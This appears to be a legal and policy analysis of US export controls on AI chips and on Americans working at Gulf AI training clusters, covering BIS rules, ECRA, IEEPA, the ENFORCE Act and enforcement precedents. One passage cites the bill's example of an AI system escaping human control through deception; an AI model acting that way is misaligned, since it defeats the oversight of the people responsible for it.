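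"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, for example, can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The same calculation with Nvidia's published speeds for its newer chips shows how quickly an operator reaches the threshold:

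| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | About 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | About 335 |
| Rubin, at its announced training speed | 140,000 | About 86 |

These numbers are small for a frontier cluster, so the rule restricts much more than frontier training. If each B200 needs about two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could power about 100,000 of them. The threshold of 335 would be about a third of one per cent of that. At 40 per cent of their peak eight-bit speed, 335 B200s would take about five years to perform 10^26 operations, roughly the scale of a frontier training run.

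An operator cannot easily stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's work across several buildings because, according to Morrison Foerster, the threshold also applies to "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads over a network as if they were one site. The operator also cannot rely on the usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of American content.

The rule also covers changes of use. Suppose a Gulf operator imports chips for local customers and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. The operator then needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. BIS says those that do not will "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products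 or videos, are exempt.

The rule also restores the old licence requirement for advanced chips going to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which affects Saudi Arabia and Qatar, both in D:4. The UAE is no longer in D:4, and some of its buyers have licence-free access, but section 744.24 still applies to those buyers. BIS has also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or lose their favoured status under the EAR. The UAE gained that status in July 2026.

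### Why the rule affects people even though it controls chips

BIS wrote the new control around the chips, although it could have regulated the people who provide computing power, since renting it out is a service. Neither BIS's outline of the rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of changes includes an amendment to section 744.6, so the US-person control has most likely not changed since August 2026. If a data centre holds a licence to serve a Chinese company, its American staff do not each need their own, unless they know of a weapons or military-intelligence use.

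The staff could still be liable if the operator has no licence. General Prohibition 10 of the EAR forbids selling, financing, using, storing or servicing an item subject to the EAR while knowing that someone has violated the regulations, or is about to, in connection with it. The prohibition is not limited to US persons. If a data centre transferred chips to an unlicensed use, an engineer who knew this and kept repairing them could be violating the regulations herself.

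General Prohibition 10 could apply even at a cluster with no American chips. According to WilmerHale, BIS took the position in another May 2025 document that Huawei's Ascend AI chips were probably designed or made in violation of US controls. In its view, using or servicing them could therefore violate the prohibition, except for technical analysis of an individual chip. An American who maintained a cluster of Ascend chips in the Gulf would risk violating it, whoever the customer was.

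BIS can reach staff this way only if there has been an earlier violation involving a chip, so it cannot use this route to stop Americans from working at a data centre that has the right licences and acceptable customers. It is also unclear how much liability BIS can attach to old arrangements. Morrison Foerster called several of the rule's claims about the legality of past remote access "contestable", and BIS itself had advised for years that cloud access was not an export.

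### Four cases in the Gulf

The table shows how these rules would apply to an American engineer and a foreign one. The chip column refers to the companies' licences, since the engineers would not normally apply for those.

| Who is working, and on what | Does the engineer need a US-person licence? | Does a company need a chip licence? |
|---|---|---|
| American at a US cloud company's Abu Dhabi site, for an American AI developer | No | Not if the company has licence-free access |
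| American at a Gulf state-linked firm, on the firm's own model | No | Depends on the firm and the host state |
| The same American, for a Chinese retailer's language model | No | Yes, above the TPP threshold |
| The same American, for a model she knows is for Chinese military intelligence | Yes | Yes, at any volume |
| Indian colleague on that military model, working in Abu Dhabi | No | Yes, at any volume |
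| The same colleague, working in California | Yes | Yes, at any volume |

#### An American at a US cloud company's site

The American keeps the machines running while a developer in San Francisco trains a model on them. She and her employer are both US persons, but neither is supporting a listed activity. This would be true even if the model were the most capable in the world, because section 744.6 has no threshold for computing power or capability.

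If the company rented 500 B200s at the site, totalling 18,000,000 TPP, to a Chinese company, it would need a licence under section 744.24, even though it is American. The November rule exempts US-headquartered companies from a separate chip requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but that exemption does not cover serving Chinese customers. A large cloud company's lawyers would probably catch the problem before it reached the engineer.

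#### An American at a Gulf state-linked firm

If she instead works for a firm that is training its own model and is partly owned by the Emirati state, she still needs no licence. The firm is not headquartered in a D:5 country, and a general-purpose model is not a weapons project. State ownership makes no difference under section 744.6. This case matters most for the Gulf because an American can lawfully help a foreign government's company build a frontier model from start to finish.

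She would need a licence if she learned that the model was for designing biological weapons. The ordinary controls would also apply to any sensitive technology she had brought from an earlier job in the United States. She could not rely on BIS's exemption for Americans at companies from favoured countries, because it applies only to the chipmaking notice.

#### The same American when the customer is Chinese

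If the firm then agrees to train a language model for a Chinese online retailer, the work falls within the subject of the policy statement because the retailer is headquartered in China. The American still needs no licence of her own, because she knows of no weapons or military-intelligence use. The firm needs one if it provides more than 12,000,000 TPP. The exemption for recommender systems would cover a program that suggests shoes to shoppers but probably not a general language model. If the firm went ahead without a required licence and she knew, General Prohibition 10 could make it unlawful for her to service the chips.

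Once she learns that the model will go to a Chinese military intelligence unit, she needs a licence to continue, and BIS would presume against granting it. This is true even if the project is below the TPP threshold or runs on foreign chips outside the EAR.

Knowledge is harder to judge when the customer plans to publish the model's weights. If a leading Chinese developer releases a strong model for anyone to download, it is highly probable that some military-intelligence unit will try it. The rules treat awareness of a high probability as knowledge, and it is enough that her work could help a listed user. Read literally, they might require her to get a licence to help train almost any good open Chinese model.

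That reading would make the condition about the model's use almost meaningless for such models. BIS more likely meant to require some connection between the project and a military user, since otherwise it would have had little reason to include the condition. But it has not said how close the connection must be. A cautious engineer would ask BIS for an advisory opinion or decline the work.

#### A foreign colleague who travels to California

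Her Indian colleague knows just as much about the military model, but he is not a US person while he lives and works in Abu Dhabi, so section 744.6 does not stop him from finishing the job. The firm could give him her tasks when she leaves the project. It would still need a licence for the chips, and he could violate General Prohibition 10 by servicing them if he knew the firm had no licence.

If he spends a month in California, he is a US person while he is there and needs a licence to work on the same cluster from his hotel, though he needed none the week before. Any code he sends from California to Abu Dhabi may also count as an export. When he flies back, the US-person control no longer covers his work, but any controlled technology he takes with him remains subject to the EAR.

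## Could Washington lawfully order Americans to stop work at a partner state's cluster?

Washington would need a new rule, based on a statute, to stop an American from helping a Gulf company build an ordinary commercial model. ECRA lets the government control Americans' activities on only six subjects, and AI is not one of them. The government would have to connect AI training to one of the six, use a different statute, or ask Congress for a new power.

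Washington could probably stop the work for a time, because BIS can act within days and courts can review very little of what it does. But an order against an ordinary commercial cluster in a friendly country might not survive a serious challenge unless the President declared an emergency.

### The six subjects

ECRA gives the President narrower power over people than over items. Section 4812 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Authority of the President*, requires the President to control exports of any kind of item under US jurisdiction. It covers the activities of US persons, "wherever located", only when they relate to "specific" weapons, projects or services on a list of six.

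| Subject in ECRA | Covered by section 744.6 in August 2026? | Possible link to an AI cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosive devices | Yes | A model or simulation that helps to design one |
| Missiles | Yes, for listed countries | The same |
| Chemical or biological weapons | Yes, worldwide | A model that helps to design or make one |
| Whole plants for chemical-weapon precursors | Yes | Slight |
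| Foreign maritime nuclear projects | No | Slight |
| Foreign military, security or intelligence services | Only military intelligence in ten countries | The cluster serves or belongs to such a service |

BIS can control AI chips because they are items, even though ECRA's list does not mention AI. The same power allowed BIS to include model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule. Neither control is a precedent for ordering an engineer to stop work. Her lawyer would argue that BIS cannot add a seventh subject to the six that Congress chose.

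BIS can partly get around the list by using its power over items. Technology counts as an item, so BIS could require a licence to share unpublished American know-how about frontier training with colleagues in Abu Dhabi. That would hamper an engineer who had brought methods from a laboratory in California, but it would do much less to stop one who replaces failed processors or runs software that anyone can download.

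### A notice about biological weapons

BIS could act fastest by giving notice that frontier training at a foreign cluster could involve support for chemical or biological weapons. The restriction on supporting those weapons applies worldwide, so BIS would not first have to add the partner state to a list of suspect countries.

BIS has a respectable argument for such a notice. In 2022 it reasoned that advanced chips supply the computing power for designing weapons, and an AI model is more directly linked to a weapon than a chip is. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. ECRA also sets a low bar for the connection, since the section after the list requires a licence for activities that "may support" the design or production of the listed weapons.

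The word "specific" is the main obstacle. A general-purpose model is not a specific biological weapon, and a company that trains one to write software has no weapons programme. In the chipmaking rule, BIS addressed a similar problem by citing China's policy of military-civil fusion, but it has identified no such policy in a Gulf state.

For the UAE, BIS would also have to justify departing from its July 2026 decision to take the country off the EAR's list of countries of concern for chemical and biological weapons. Representative Kamlager-Dove's office (2026) published a letter in which members of Congress complained that Commerce had given no evidence of a lower risk of proliferation. If they are right, BIS could find facts to support a notice, but it would have to abandon the judgement it had made a few months before. Saudi Arabia and Qatar are still on the list, so a notice about clusters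 there would be easier to defend.

The argument is also too broad, because it would apply equally to training in the United States. If OpenAI trained the same model in Abu Dhabi and in Texas, the two copies would be equally useful to someone making a weapon. BIS could reply that a host state might seize the weights of a model on its territory. That is a real concern, but it is about who controls the model, and it would apply even if the model had no biology capabilities.

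BIS could bind a few named companies within a day by oral notice. A public notice for the whole industry would take longer to draft but could then take effect within days, as the 2022 notice did.

### A cluster with ties to an intelligence service

The sixth subject fits some Gulf clusters more closely. In December 2022 Congress widened the clause from military intelligence to "foreign military, security, or intelligence services", which covers regular armed forces, internal security agencies and civilian intelligence agencies.

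Congress did not limit the clause to adversaries, and one of the cases that had drawn attention to the problem involved a Gulf partner, the UAE. In 2019 Reuters revealed that the UAE had hired more than a dozen former US intelligence operatives, who hacked dissidents, journalists and Americans, according to a Reuters report in Internazionale, *US lawmakers urge Trump to ban Americans from aiding Chinese security agencies* (2026). Lawmakers wrote in a letter published by Senator Wyden's office (2026) that the 2022 change was meant to keep Americans from helping agencies that spy on such people.

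Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs G42, the company behind Stargate UAE. In an August 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), a senator expressed alarm that companies tied to "the nation's top intelligence official" would receive advanced AI chips without a licence. The government could argue that work for such a company "relates to" an intelligence service because the same man directs both.

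That argument is weak if it rests on the chairman alone, because a company does not become an intelligence service when an intelligence official chairs it. The government would have a much stronger case if the cluster reserved part of its capacity for the service, or if the company analysed data on the service's behalf. Americans maintaining that part of the site would then, in substance, be working for the service. It would be harder to justify stopping their colleagues elsewhere on the campus, who might be training a model for an American customer.

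BIS cannot yet use a notice to order Americans to stop this work, because a notice can cover only the uses and users already in section 744.6. BIS would first have to amend that section.

### The proposal of July 2024

BIS proposed such an amendment on 29 July 2024, under the Biden administration. It would replace the entry for military intelligence with controls on American support for armed forces, military production and intelligence services of all kinds. A separate proposal issued the same day covered security services, such as police forces.

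The draft would have settled much of the uncertainty about clusters linked to intelligence services. It defined an "intelligence end user" as a government intelligence or reconnaissance organisation, or any entity performing functions on its behalf. BIS listed processing, analysis and surveillance among those functions, and a company could do all three with AI. BIS could also have named intelligence end users on the Entity List, so that an engineer would not have to work out whom her employer served.

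BIS also meant the control to cover ordinary work, and gave information-technology services for everyday business activities as an example. An American would need a licence to keep an intelligence agency's email running or to maintain its AI servers.

The country lists would have made a large difference in the Gulf:

- The military controls would have applied only to Country Group D:5 and Macau, so they would not have covered a cluster run for the Saudi or Emirati armed forces.
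- The intelligence control would have applied to 45 countries, including all six Gulf monarchies, but it left out countries in groups A:5 and A:6.

BIS has since moved the UAE into A:5. If it adopted the 2024 formula unchanged, the control would cover American help for Saudi, Qatari, Kuwaiti, Bahraini and Omani intelligence, but not Emirati. But BIS chose the formula, and nothing in ECRA exempts A:5 countries from such a control.

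Even where the control applied, it would have required a license rather than banning the work outright. BIS planned to judge applications involving the Gulf states case by case and to keep its presumption of denial for countries such as China and Iran. The control would also have exempted some administrative services, routine work by freight carriers and certain work for the US government.

BIS never finalized the proposal. According to IANS's *US lawmakers seek China intelligence work ban* (2026), six members of Congress from both parties asked the Commerce Secretary to do so in August 2026. In November, BIS assigned its rule on remote access to chips the section number 744.24, which the proposal had reserved for intelligence users.

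The lawmakers also wanted a different kind of country list, one that named trusted states. Americans would need a licence to do business with the intelligence or security agencies of any country not on it. To qualify, a state would need a strong human-rights record and would have to refrain from surveillance against the United States. The UAE would have trouble meeting that test, so the lawmakers' version would probably cover it, while BIS's formula now leaves it out.

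The long delay was a matter of choice, as the dates of BIS's other rules show.

| BIS measure | Made public | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Control on support for military intelligence | 15 January 2021 | 16 March 2021 |
| Notice about Chinese chipmaking | 7 October 2022 | 12 October 2022 |
| Proposal on military and intelligence services | 29 July 2024 | Not by August 2026 |
| Rule on remote access to chips | 16 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 |

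BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*, the first rule in the table, invited comments but set an effective date without waiting for them. Commerce again relied on ECRA to skip the usual proposal and comment period for the November 2026 rule, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). BIS already has a draft on intelligence services and could put a version of it into force within weeks.

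### Emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the legal basis for most American sanctions. The President must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He may then prohibit Americans from dealing in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A cluster that belongs to an Emirati company is such property, and the Treasury has long treated services and contracts as property too.

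IEEPA therefore fits an ordinary commercial cluster better than ECRA does. The President would have to connect the ban to the threat he had declared, which might be the loss of American control over the most capable models. He would not have to connect the model to a biological weapon or the owner to a spy service.

Sanctions on Russia provide a close precedent. Under an executive order of April 2022, the Treasury prohibited US persons "wherever located" from supplying certain services to anyone in Russia. The ban first covered accounting and management consulting, and the Treasury added quantum computing that September and several kinds of IT support in 2024. The same wording, applied to an Abu Dhabi cluster, would forbid most of what an American engineer does there. The accounting and quantum bans took effect about a month after they were announced, and the IT ban after three months, but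 an executive order can take effect the day the President signs it.

The law does not bar a President from declaring an emergency over a friendly country. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies concerning Canada and Brazil, and courts seldom second-guess such declarations. It would still be awkward for a President to call an approved data centre in the UAE an extraordinary threat. Russia was at war with a country the United States was supporting, whereas the UAE is a partner whose access to American chips Washington has just widened.

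The Supreme Court has since limited the President's emergency powers, holding 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) that IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to impose tariffs. The ruling is only a modest obstacle to a ban on services, because IEEPA's list of powers does not mention tariffs, which are taxes, but does include "prevent" and "prohibit". Still, the case suggests that the justices will read the statute closely when a President puts it to a new use.

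IEEPA also has an exception for "information or informational materials", which may cover some AI work. In 2020 federal judges relied on it when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. An American who sends training code to Abu Dhabi could argue that the code is information too, but that argument would not cover physical work such as replacing a cooling pump.

The exception does not protect information that the government controls under certain export laws, but this part of IEEPA still refers to the Export Administration Act of 1979, which Congress has repealed. The *ENFORCE Act* (2024), a bill in Congress on AI exports, would have replaced that reference with one to ECRA. Without that change, lawyers can dispute whether the government may use IEEPA to stop an American from sending controlled software or model weights.

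### Defence services

Section 744.6 does not apply where the State Department already requires a licence. State controls "defence services" under the Arms Export Control Act and its arms regulations. The term covers training foreign forces and helping foreigners design, build, repair or use weapons and other items on the US Munitions List. An American would probably need State's permission today to tune a targeting model for the Emirati air force, but probably not to maintain the cluster where the air force rents capacity.

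In July 2024 State proposed to widen the term. Thompson Hine's *Commerce and State Departments Issue Proposed Rules Addressing Restrictions on U.S. Persons* (2024) describes the State and Commerce proposals as separate but complementary. State would control assistance that "creates, supports, or improves" foreign intelligence activities, even if no weapon was involved, and would place similar controls on assistance to military operations. BIS would cover routine support that State left out, such as equipment repair and ordinary IT services. Under the two drafts, an American who built a model to sort intercepted messages for Saudi intelligence would apply to State for permission, while a colleague who kept the servers running would apply to BIS.

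The President could also put frontier AI training on the Munitions List. This would be drastic, but the government treated commercial encryption software as a munition until 1996. The Arms Export Control Act bars courts from reviewing a decision to designate something as a defence article or service, so the listing would be hard to challenge directly. It would also subject American laboratories to arms-licensing rules, and they could then need permission to let their foreign employees work on models. A government that wanted only to control clusters in the Gulf would have little reason to impose those rules on its own laboratories.

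### The ENFORCE Act and its successors

The surest way to fill the gap in ECRA is for Congress to add AI to the list. Representative Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and three colleagues from both parties tried to do so in May 2024 with the ENFORCE Act. The bill would have let the President control Americans' activities relating to "covered" AI systems, wherever those Americans were. He could have required a licence for work that might support the design, development, operation or maintenance of such a system, and for related services. That describes an engineer's job at a training cluster almost exactly, and the bill had no country limit that would have excluded clusters in partner states.

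A system would have been covered if it performed at a high level on tasks that seriously endanger national security, or if someone could foreseeably modify it to do so. The sponsors gave three examples: making it much easier to obtain weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A system that could reasonably be expected to develop such abilities would also have counted, so BIS could have applied the control while a model was still in training. Commerce would have had a year to write a permanent definition.

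The committee approved the bill 43 to 3, according to WTTL's *AI Export Controls Act Clears House Committee*, but it never became law. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists it as defunct in its entry *ENFORCE Act* (2024).

SIIA, a software industry trade association, opposed the ENFORCE Act. In *Markup of H.R. 8315, the ENFORCE Act* (2024), it argued that export licences suit finished products, but engineers keep adjusting AI models. This problem would be even harder for an American at a training cluster, because she would need a licence before anyone knew what the model could do.

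Opponents of a US-person order can use the bill's history as evidence. In a summary for colleagues, the House Foreign Affairs Committee said that BIS lacked "clear legal authority" over AI systems. The committee warned that American researchers could work in Chinese laboratories on AI capable of producing advanced bioweapons, with "no way for BIS to respond". *The ENFORCE Act*, a commentary by the law firm Snell & Wilmer, also concluded that BIS "arguably" lacked authority to regulate AI systems without the Act.

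The committee's warning was too strong, since BIS can already require a licence for work that could support a biological weapon. The controls do have a gap, though, for someone who helps build a powerful general model and knows of no weapons use.

Outside Congress, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race against China* (2024) described the bill more modestly, as a clarification that BIS's existing authority extended to model weights. That is a fair description of the provisions on items, and BIS did control weights eight months later without the Act. But the provisions on people were more than a clarification, because they would have added a new subject to ECRA's closed list.

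Judges usually give little weight to a failed bill, since Congress may drop a proposal for many reasons, including a belief that existing law already covers the matter. They have sometimes given it more weight when an agency claimed a large new power that Congress had considered and not granted, as the Supreme Court did in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a case about power plant emissions. An engineer's lawyers would quote the sponsors on whether existing law already granted the power, and the government would have to explain why the chairman of the committee responsible for ECRA had been mistaken.

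Later bills have mostly moved away from controls on people. The closest successor appears to be Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill to stop American developers from advancing AI in China, which Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists, but it would not cover a cluster in the Gulf. Another Senate bill, S.3519, would extend ECRA to remote access to controlled items by customers from China and other countries of concern, according to Congress Docket's summary. It would regulate the customers' use of computing power, regardless of who maintains the machines.

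In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved another group of export bills. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026), members wanted to close loopholes through which China obtains American technology such as Nvidia chips. Congress is willing to tighten controls on AI, but it has focused on Chinese access to American products. An order to Americans at an Emirati company would address a different concern.

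### What a court could review

Companies that object to a federal rule normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). A judge can strike the rule down if the agency ignored important evidence, reasoned badly or misread the statute. ECRA exempts BIS from that review, so an engineer could not win by showing that BIS had exaggerated the risk of biological weapons or contradicted its own decision about the UAE.

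She could still claim that BIS had acted entirely outside its powers, but the Supreme Court has made such claims very hard to win. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), it limited them to cases in which an agency violates a specific prohibition in a statute. ECRA's list of six subjects grants power and does not expressly forbid BIS to control AI work. The government would argue that her claim therefore fails. Her lawyers would answer that the list is closed, and that letting BIS add to it would defeat its purpose.

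Commerce put a Xinjiang company owned by a Hong Kong clothing group on the Entity List over forced labour, and the company argued that ECRA did not allow a listing on that ground. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), which is typical of such cases, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing because the statute did not clearly rule out that ground.

*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the best-known recent ruling on agency power, may therefore matter less here than it seems. The Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, but it based that duty on the APA's provisions for judicial review, from which ECRA exempts BIS. The ruling would have more force against a Treasury rule under IEEPA, which has no such exemption. The government would thus have a choice between ECRA, which offers weak textual support for a stop-work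 order but strong protection from lawsuits, and IEEPA, which offers stronger textual support but weaker protection.

An engineer could also raise the point as a defence if the government prosecuted her. Judges interpret criminal statutes for themselves and might reject a doubtful reading of "specific" biological weapons. But she would have to risk punishment to get a ruling, and few employers would want to be the test case. By the time a court ruled, the Americans might have been away from the cluster for a year or more.

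Claims about the freedom to work or travel abroad would probably fail. In *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), the Supreme Court confirmed that Congress can impose duties on citizens living abroad. In *Regan v. Wald* (1984), it upheld restrictions that prevented most Americans from paying for a trip to Cuba. Ordinary limits on a person's occupation need only a rational justification, and national security easily qualifies.

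### Researchers and free speech

Free speech gives researchers a better claim, because some of their work is expression. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about the export rules on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A researcher could argue that an order requiring her to get a licence before writing code, publishing a training method or teaching a class is censorship in advance, but a technician who installs network cables could not make that argument about his work.

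The government would rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving foreign terrorist organisations training or expert advice, even on how to settle disputes peacefully. The Court distinguished work coordinated with a banned group from independent speech, which the law did not prohibit. By the same reasoning, the government could stop an American from advising a Gulf company on a training run, but she could still publish her views on how to do it.

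But a cloud company in a partner country is very different from a terrorist organisation. The Court relied on findings by Congress and the State Department that even innocent help to such groups would free resources for violence. Officials would need comparable findings about the cluster, and a general worry that a powerful model could be misused might not be enough. A narrow order against hands-on maintenance and paid engineering for a named company would be much more likely to survive a court challenge than a ban on all assistance to foreign AI.

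The EAR exclude published information and most "fundamental research", meaning research whose results the scientists intend to publish and have not agreed to keep secret. In its 2024 proposal, BIS said that under its longstanding policy, US-person controls do not restrict activities relating to such material, and it offered to write this into the definition of support. The current eCFR text states the exclusion only for the chipmaking notice, so BIS could try to leave it out of a notice about AI, but that would invite the lawsuit a researcher is most likely to win.

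The exclusion would protect a good deal of work at a Gulf university that publishes its methods and releases its models for anyone to download. It would do little for Americans at a commercial laboratory whose training code and weights are trade secrets. It would not clearly protect technicians at either place, because processors are physical items even when the models running on them are publicly available.

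## Would Americans abroad obey, and could they be made to?

If Washington ordered Americans to stop work at an offshore cluster, those employed by an American company would probably stop within days, because the company would make them. Those on a host state's payroll could keep working, and Washington might take years to punish them. There appears to be no publicly known BIS penalty or prosecution for work that section 744.6 restricts, so the best evidence of what people do when they have a choice comes from cases under other laws.

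### The penalties

An engineer who ignored an order could face a civil fine, criminal prosecution or both. The maximum penalty depends on the law behind the order.

| Law behind the order | Maximum civil fine per violation | Maximum criminal penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ECRA | $374,474, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more | $1 million and 20 years in prison |
| IEEPA | $377,700, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more | $1 million and 20 years in prison |
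| Arms Export Control Act | $1,271,078, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more | $1 million and 20 years in prison |

The civil fine amounts come from Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Export Controls and Sanctions Regulatory Agencies Increase Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025). They normally rise with inflation each year, but agencies kept the 2025 amounts for 2026 because a government shutdown left a gap in the price data, according to Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026*.

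It is unclear what "the value of the transaction" would mean when the violation is a job. If BIS counted a year's salary of $400,000, the maximum fine would be $800,000. Under ECRA, BIS can consider how serious the violation was, how culpable the violator was and whether she cooperated, according to a BIS rule in the Federal Register (2024).

To get a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove that the engineer acted wilfully, which broadly means she knew her conduct was unlawful. A BIS notice addressed to her by name would be good evidence of that. BIS can impose a civil fine without proving wilfulness.

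The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not need to arrest an American engineer abroad to bring a case against her. It can send the charges by registered mail to her last known address. If she ignores them, she can lose by default, although the government may struggle to collect the fine if she has no money in the United States. BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a person from taking part in transactions involving items subject to the Export Administration Regulations. An engineer under a denial order would be hard to employ at any data centre with American chips.

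### Where the pressure would come from

Most engineers at an American company would have little to decide. The company is also a US person, so it faces the same fines and could lose its export privileges. Its compliance department would probably read a BIS notice the day it came out and shut off site access for the staff it covered. An engineer who disagreed could resign, but she would lose her employer's tools and accounts.

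An American employed by a host state has no such department to stop her. Her employer's lawyers have no duty to explain US law to her and may prefer not to. She would have to find her own lawyer and then perhaps tell her manager that she could no longer do her job.

Host-state employers have their own reasons to respect an American order. YMTC asked its core American staff to leave in 2022, even though it was not a US person. A Gulf operator that hoped to keep buying Nvidia chips might do the same. An operator that Washington had already cut off from those chips would have much less to lose by keeping its American staff.

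The engineer's ties to home also matter. She may have a house, a pension and a bank account in the United States, and prosecutors can seek forfeiture of money she earned from the crime. The State Department can refuse a passport to anyone wanted on a federal felony warrant. Without a valid passport, she would find it hard to travel and might need special treatment from the host state to renew her residence permit. She would also risk arrest whenever she went home to see her parents.

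Virgil Griffith, an American programmer who lived in Singapore, gave a talk on cryptocurrency in North Korea in April 2019, after the State Department had refused him permission to travel there. The FBI arrested him at Los Angeles airport that November, and in 2022 a judge sentenced him to 63 months in prison for conspiring to violate IEEPA. His offence was providing services rather than shipping goods. But North Korea was under comprehensive sanctions and he had discussed how to evade them, so a prosecutor would have a much weaker case against someone who repaired servers in Abu Dhabi.

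Extradition would be little use while the engineer stayed in the Gulf. The United States has no extradition treaty with any of the Gulf monarchies, and a government that wanted its cluster to keep running would have little reason to hand over the people who ran it. American prosecutors have had the same problem with Chinese hackers who live abroad. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, they have long charged such hackers but have extradited and convicted only one Chinese intelligence officer for hacking. An American engineer is more likely than those hackers to want to go to the United States, since it is her home.

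### Fear or caution in 2022?

There appear to be no publicly known BIS fines or criminal convictions under section 744.6. There may still have been cases, because BIS can close a case with a warning letter, which describes an apparent violation and urges compliance without imposing a fine.

BIS's best-known penalties are for shipping goods. An American company agreed to pay $252 million, BIS's second-largest penalty ever, after sending chipmaking equipment to a Chinese company on the Entity List. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$252 million penalty highlights consequences of misunderstanding regulations* explains that the company had moved part of its production to South Korea. BIS also pursues small shipments. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) describes a Californian manufacturer that sold about $400,000 of brushes to two listed Chinese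 companies. BIS imposed a penalty of $1.7 million, a quarter of the maximum for 18 violations, but suspended it.

Americans at Chinese fabs in October 2022 had no example of anyone punished for doing their kind of work. They stopped within days anyway, probably mostly because their employers were cautious. The American toolmakers and ASML acted before BIS had explained what the notice covered. Fear of enforcement mattered chiefly to these employers, because BIS could bring charges against them over their goods.

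Even Chinese companies such as Naura often acted before their American employees did. Some individuals surely worried about their own liability, since Gerald Yin later gave up his citizenship. But few Americans in 2022 seem to have had to choose between obeying the rule and obeying an employer that openly wanted them to break it. A Gulf state might put its American staff in that position, as the UAE had done a few years before 2022.

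### The hackers of Project Raven

Project Raven was a hacking programme that Americans helped run for an Emirati intelligence agency. Until the end of 2015, they worked for a US contractor that had State Department approval. The UAE then moved the work to DarkMatter, an Emirati company without that approval. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) records what happened next, in a statement of facts that three of the American managers accepted.

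DarkMatter did not have enough hacking expertise, so it hired the contractor's managers Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke at higher pay. The contractor had told them, in writing and in person, that they could not lawfully continue without a licence of their own. None applied for one. They kept working in the same building, at the same terminals, and recruited former colleagues by telling them about the better pay and larger budget.

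Their team broke into phones and online accounts around the world, including in the United States. It bought one hacking tool from an American company for about $750,000 and turned it into a system that could take over a phone without its owner touching anything. Adams was involved until December 2017, Gericke until November 2018 and Baier until November 2019.

In September 2021 the three men settled with prosecutors and paid $750,000, $600,000 and $335,000, sums based on what they had earned at DarkMatter. They had 60 days to resign from any job with the UAE's security agencies or those agencies' contractors, and they promised never to work for them again. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if the men kept to the terms. If the men broke the terms, they could not contest extradition, even from a country without an extradition treaty.

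Three former U.S. intelligence and military personnel agreed to pay $1.68M in a deal that a senior Justice Department official called "first-of-its-kind" (HSToday, *Three Former U.S. Intelligence Community and Military Personnel to Pay $1.68M*). Lawyers quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Prosecuting Project Raven* thought the deal "extraordinarily lenient". The State Department later barred all three from exporting defence articles or services, in a 2022 Federal Register notice.

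This is the closest precedent for a host state that hires away a departing American company's staff. The men understood the law better than most engineers would, yet they broke it for two to four years. Very little had changed for them except their employer and their pay. If Microsoft left an Emirati cluster, the local operator could make Microsoft's engineers the same offer that same day.

The DarkMatter case is less useful for estimating how many Americans would accept such jobs. The agreement covers three managers who joined the company and doesn't include the number who turned it down. Some of the contractor's remaining employees objected when former colleagues asked them for restricted information.

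Prosecutors would probably also give an AI engineer lower priority. The Raven team had hacked people in the United States, which is a serious crime whoever employs the hacker, and the charges against the three men included computer fraud. An engineer who replaces failed processors has no such victims, so the FBI might spend far less time on her case.

### Daniel Duggan's arrest in Australia

Daniel Duggan, a former US Marine Corps pilot, moved to Australia in 2002 and became an Australian citizen. American prosecutors accuse him of helping to train Chinese military pilots in South Africa between 2009 and 2012 without permission. He denies it, and no court has tried him.

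A US grand jury indicted him in 2017, while he was living in China. The indictment stayed sealed, and nothing more happened in public until he returned to Australia in 2022. Australian police arrested him that October at the US government's request. CNN (2022) reported the charges after a US court unsealed them in December. The charges carry a combined maximum of 65 years in prison: five for conspiracy, 20 for each of two arms-export offences, and 20 for conspiracy to launder money.

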